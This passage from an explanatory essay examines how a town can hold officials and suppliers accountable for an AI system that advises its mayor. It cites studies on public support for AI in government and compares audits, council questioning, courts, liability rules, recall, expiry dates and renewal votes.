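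Support can also fall quickly. In the British experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, 45% of those who read about human officials wanted the state to use more AI. Among those who read about the benefits of AI together with one of its risks, between 66% and 71% wanted less. Trust in government was also lower in this group than among those who read about human officials. The researchers suggest that early gains could encourage wider use until people notice what they have lost, a pattern they call "failure by success". The scenarios were hypothetical, so a real system with a good record might win more support.

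But experiencing a system's good results may not be enough to win residents' support. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment in which a human manager or an AI assigned tasks to more than 1,500 workers. Weeks later, the experience had made little difference to the workers' views on AI in government decisions, while factual information could change those views significantly. A published audit might therefore affect support for the town's system more than years without flooded basements would.

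People who lose a political argument also need a reason to accept the result. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested a tool in which an AI interviews people about their experiences of a policy issue and displays their answers alongside predicted support for the policy. All 181 participants saw decisions that went against their stated preferences, but those who explored the display thought the process was more legitimate. West-siders who heard from people with flooded basements might resent the drains less. But the tool could also make a bad decision easier to accept, so a town shouldn't treat residents' acceptance as evidence that the decision was right.

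### What each remedy can correct

Elections come too rarely and cover too many issues to correct every kind of failure. A town has other remedies, which address different parts of the arrangement.

| Remedy | What it can correct | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Council questioning | missing reasons, a badly chosen aim, plans still in progress | hidden faults in the system |
| Audit | poor checking, repeated errors, misleading claims by the supplier | disputes about aims |
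| Courts | unlawful decisions and, in some cases, uncompensated losses | lawful but foolish decisions |
| Recall | an official whom voters no longer want to keep until the next election | the software and the contract |
| Expiry date | a system that stays in use because nobody reconsiders it | decisions already made |
| Vote on renewal | an arrangement that most residents no longer want | particular faults in the instructions or data |

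The council can act fastest, since it can call the mayor in within weeks, while the town can still cancel a drainage contract cheaply. Fearon notes that politicians may sometimes answer to other elected officials, as well as to voters and courts. But councillors from the mayor's own party may go easy on her, and her opponents may attack every override. An independent auditor's report would give both sides the same facts.

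Santoro objects that audits come too late, and wants governments to set limits on objectives, data and automatic action before they buy a system. He is right that an audit can't undo a mistake such as a drain built in the wrong street. But the mayor will use the system again, and an audit of this year's advice can improve the limits for next year's. The council could also, as he suggests, make the supplier prove before the purchase that its system respects those limits.

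Courts are most useful when the mayor breaks the law, for example by letting the system make a decision that the law assigns to her. They usually send such a decision back rather than choose a better policy themselves. The deadline for going to court can also be short. In England, a resident must normally apply within three months, which may be long before a storm shows whether the drains work.

A resident who has lost money may also want compensation. Suppose a flood costs a homeowner $100,000, and a jury finds the AI's supplier 30% at fault, the town 60% and the homeowner 10%. If each defendant pays only its own share and the supplier is bankrupt, the homeowner gets $60,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the homeowner can collect the whole $90,000 from the town. If the jury had shifted 10 percentage points of fault from the supplier to the homeowner, the homeowner could recover at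 most $80,000.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest applying joint and several liability to those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. In their experiment, jurors who learned about such a rule rarely moved their findings across the threshold that triggers it. However, American law often protects governments from damages claims over policy choices, so residents may have no claim against the town. The town's contract should at least require the supplier to pay for losses caused by defects that the supplier knew about and concealed.

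Recall is poorly suited to detecting carelessness. Organisers need voters to be angry enough to sign a petition, and an override that closes a popular bus route will anger them more than 200 recommendations signed unread. Recall makes more sense as a response to serious misconduct, such as hiding the record or asking the supplier to change the system's advice. Voters should also find out whether the official's replacement would keep the same system.

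If the council authorises the system for only two years, its supporters have to win a vote to keep it, instead of its opponents having to win one to end it. But the council can't realistically let the authorisation lapse if the town no longer has anyone who can do the work. The town could run without the system for one month a year to make sure it still can. The auditor should also report about three months before the expiry date, so that the council has time to change suppliers or hire staff if it decides not to renew.

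A public vote on renewal lets residents judge the AI system separately from the mayor. Her re-election would not show that they want the system, any more than her first election did. If the same ballot also asked about renewal, they could keep her and drop the system.

Such a vote is less useful when residents like the system but object to one of the instructions it follows, because they would have to reject the whole system to remove that instruction. The council can change an instruction at any meeting, so it makes sense to leave those changes to the council and ask residents every four years or so whether they want to keep the arrangement. Before they vote, the town should send them a page listing the main recommendations, what the mayor did with each, and what happened next.
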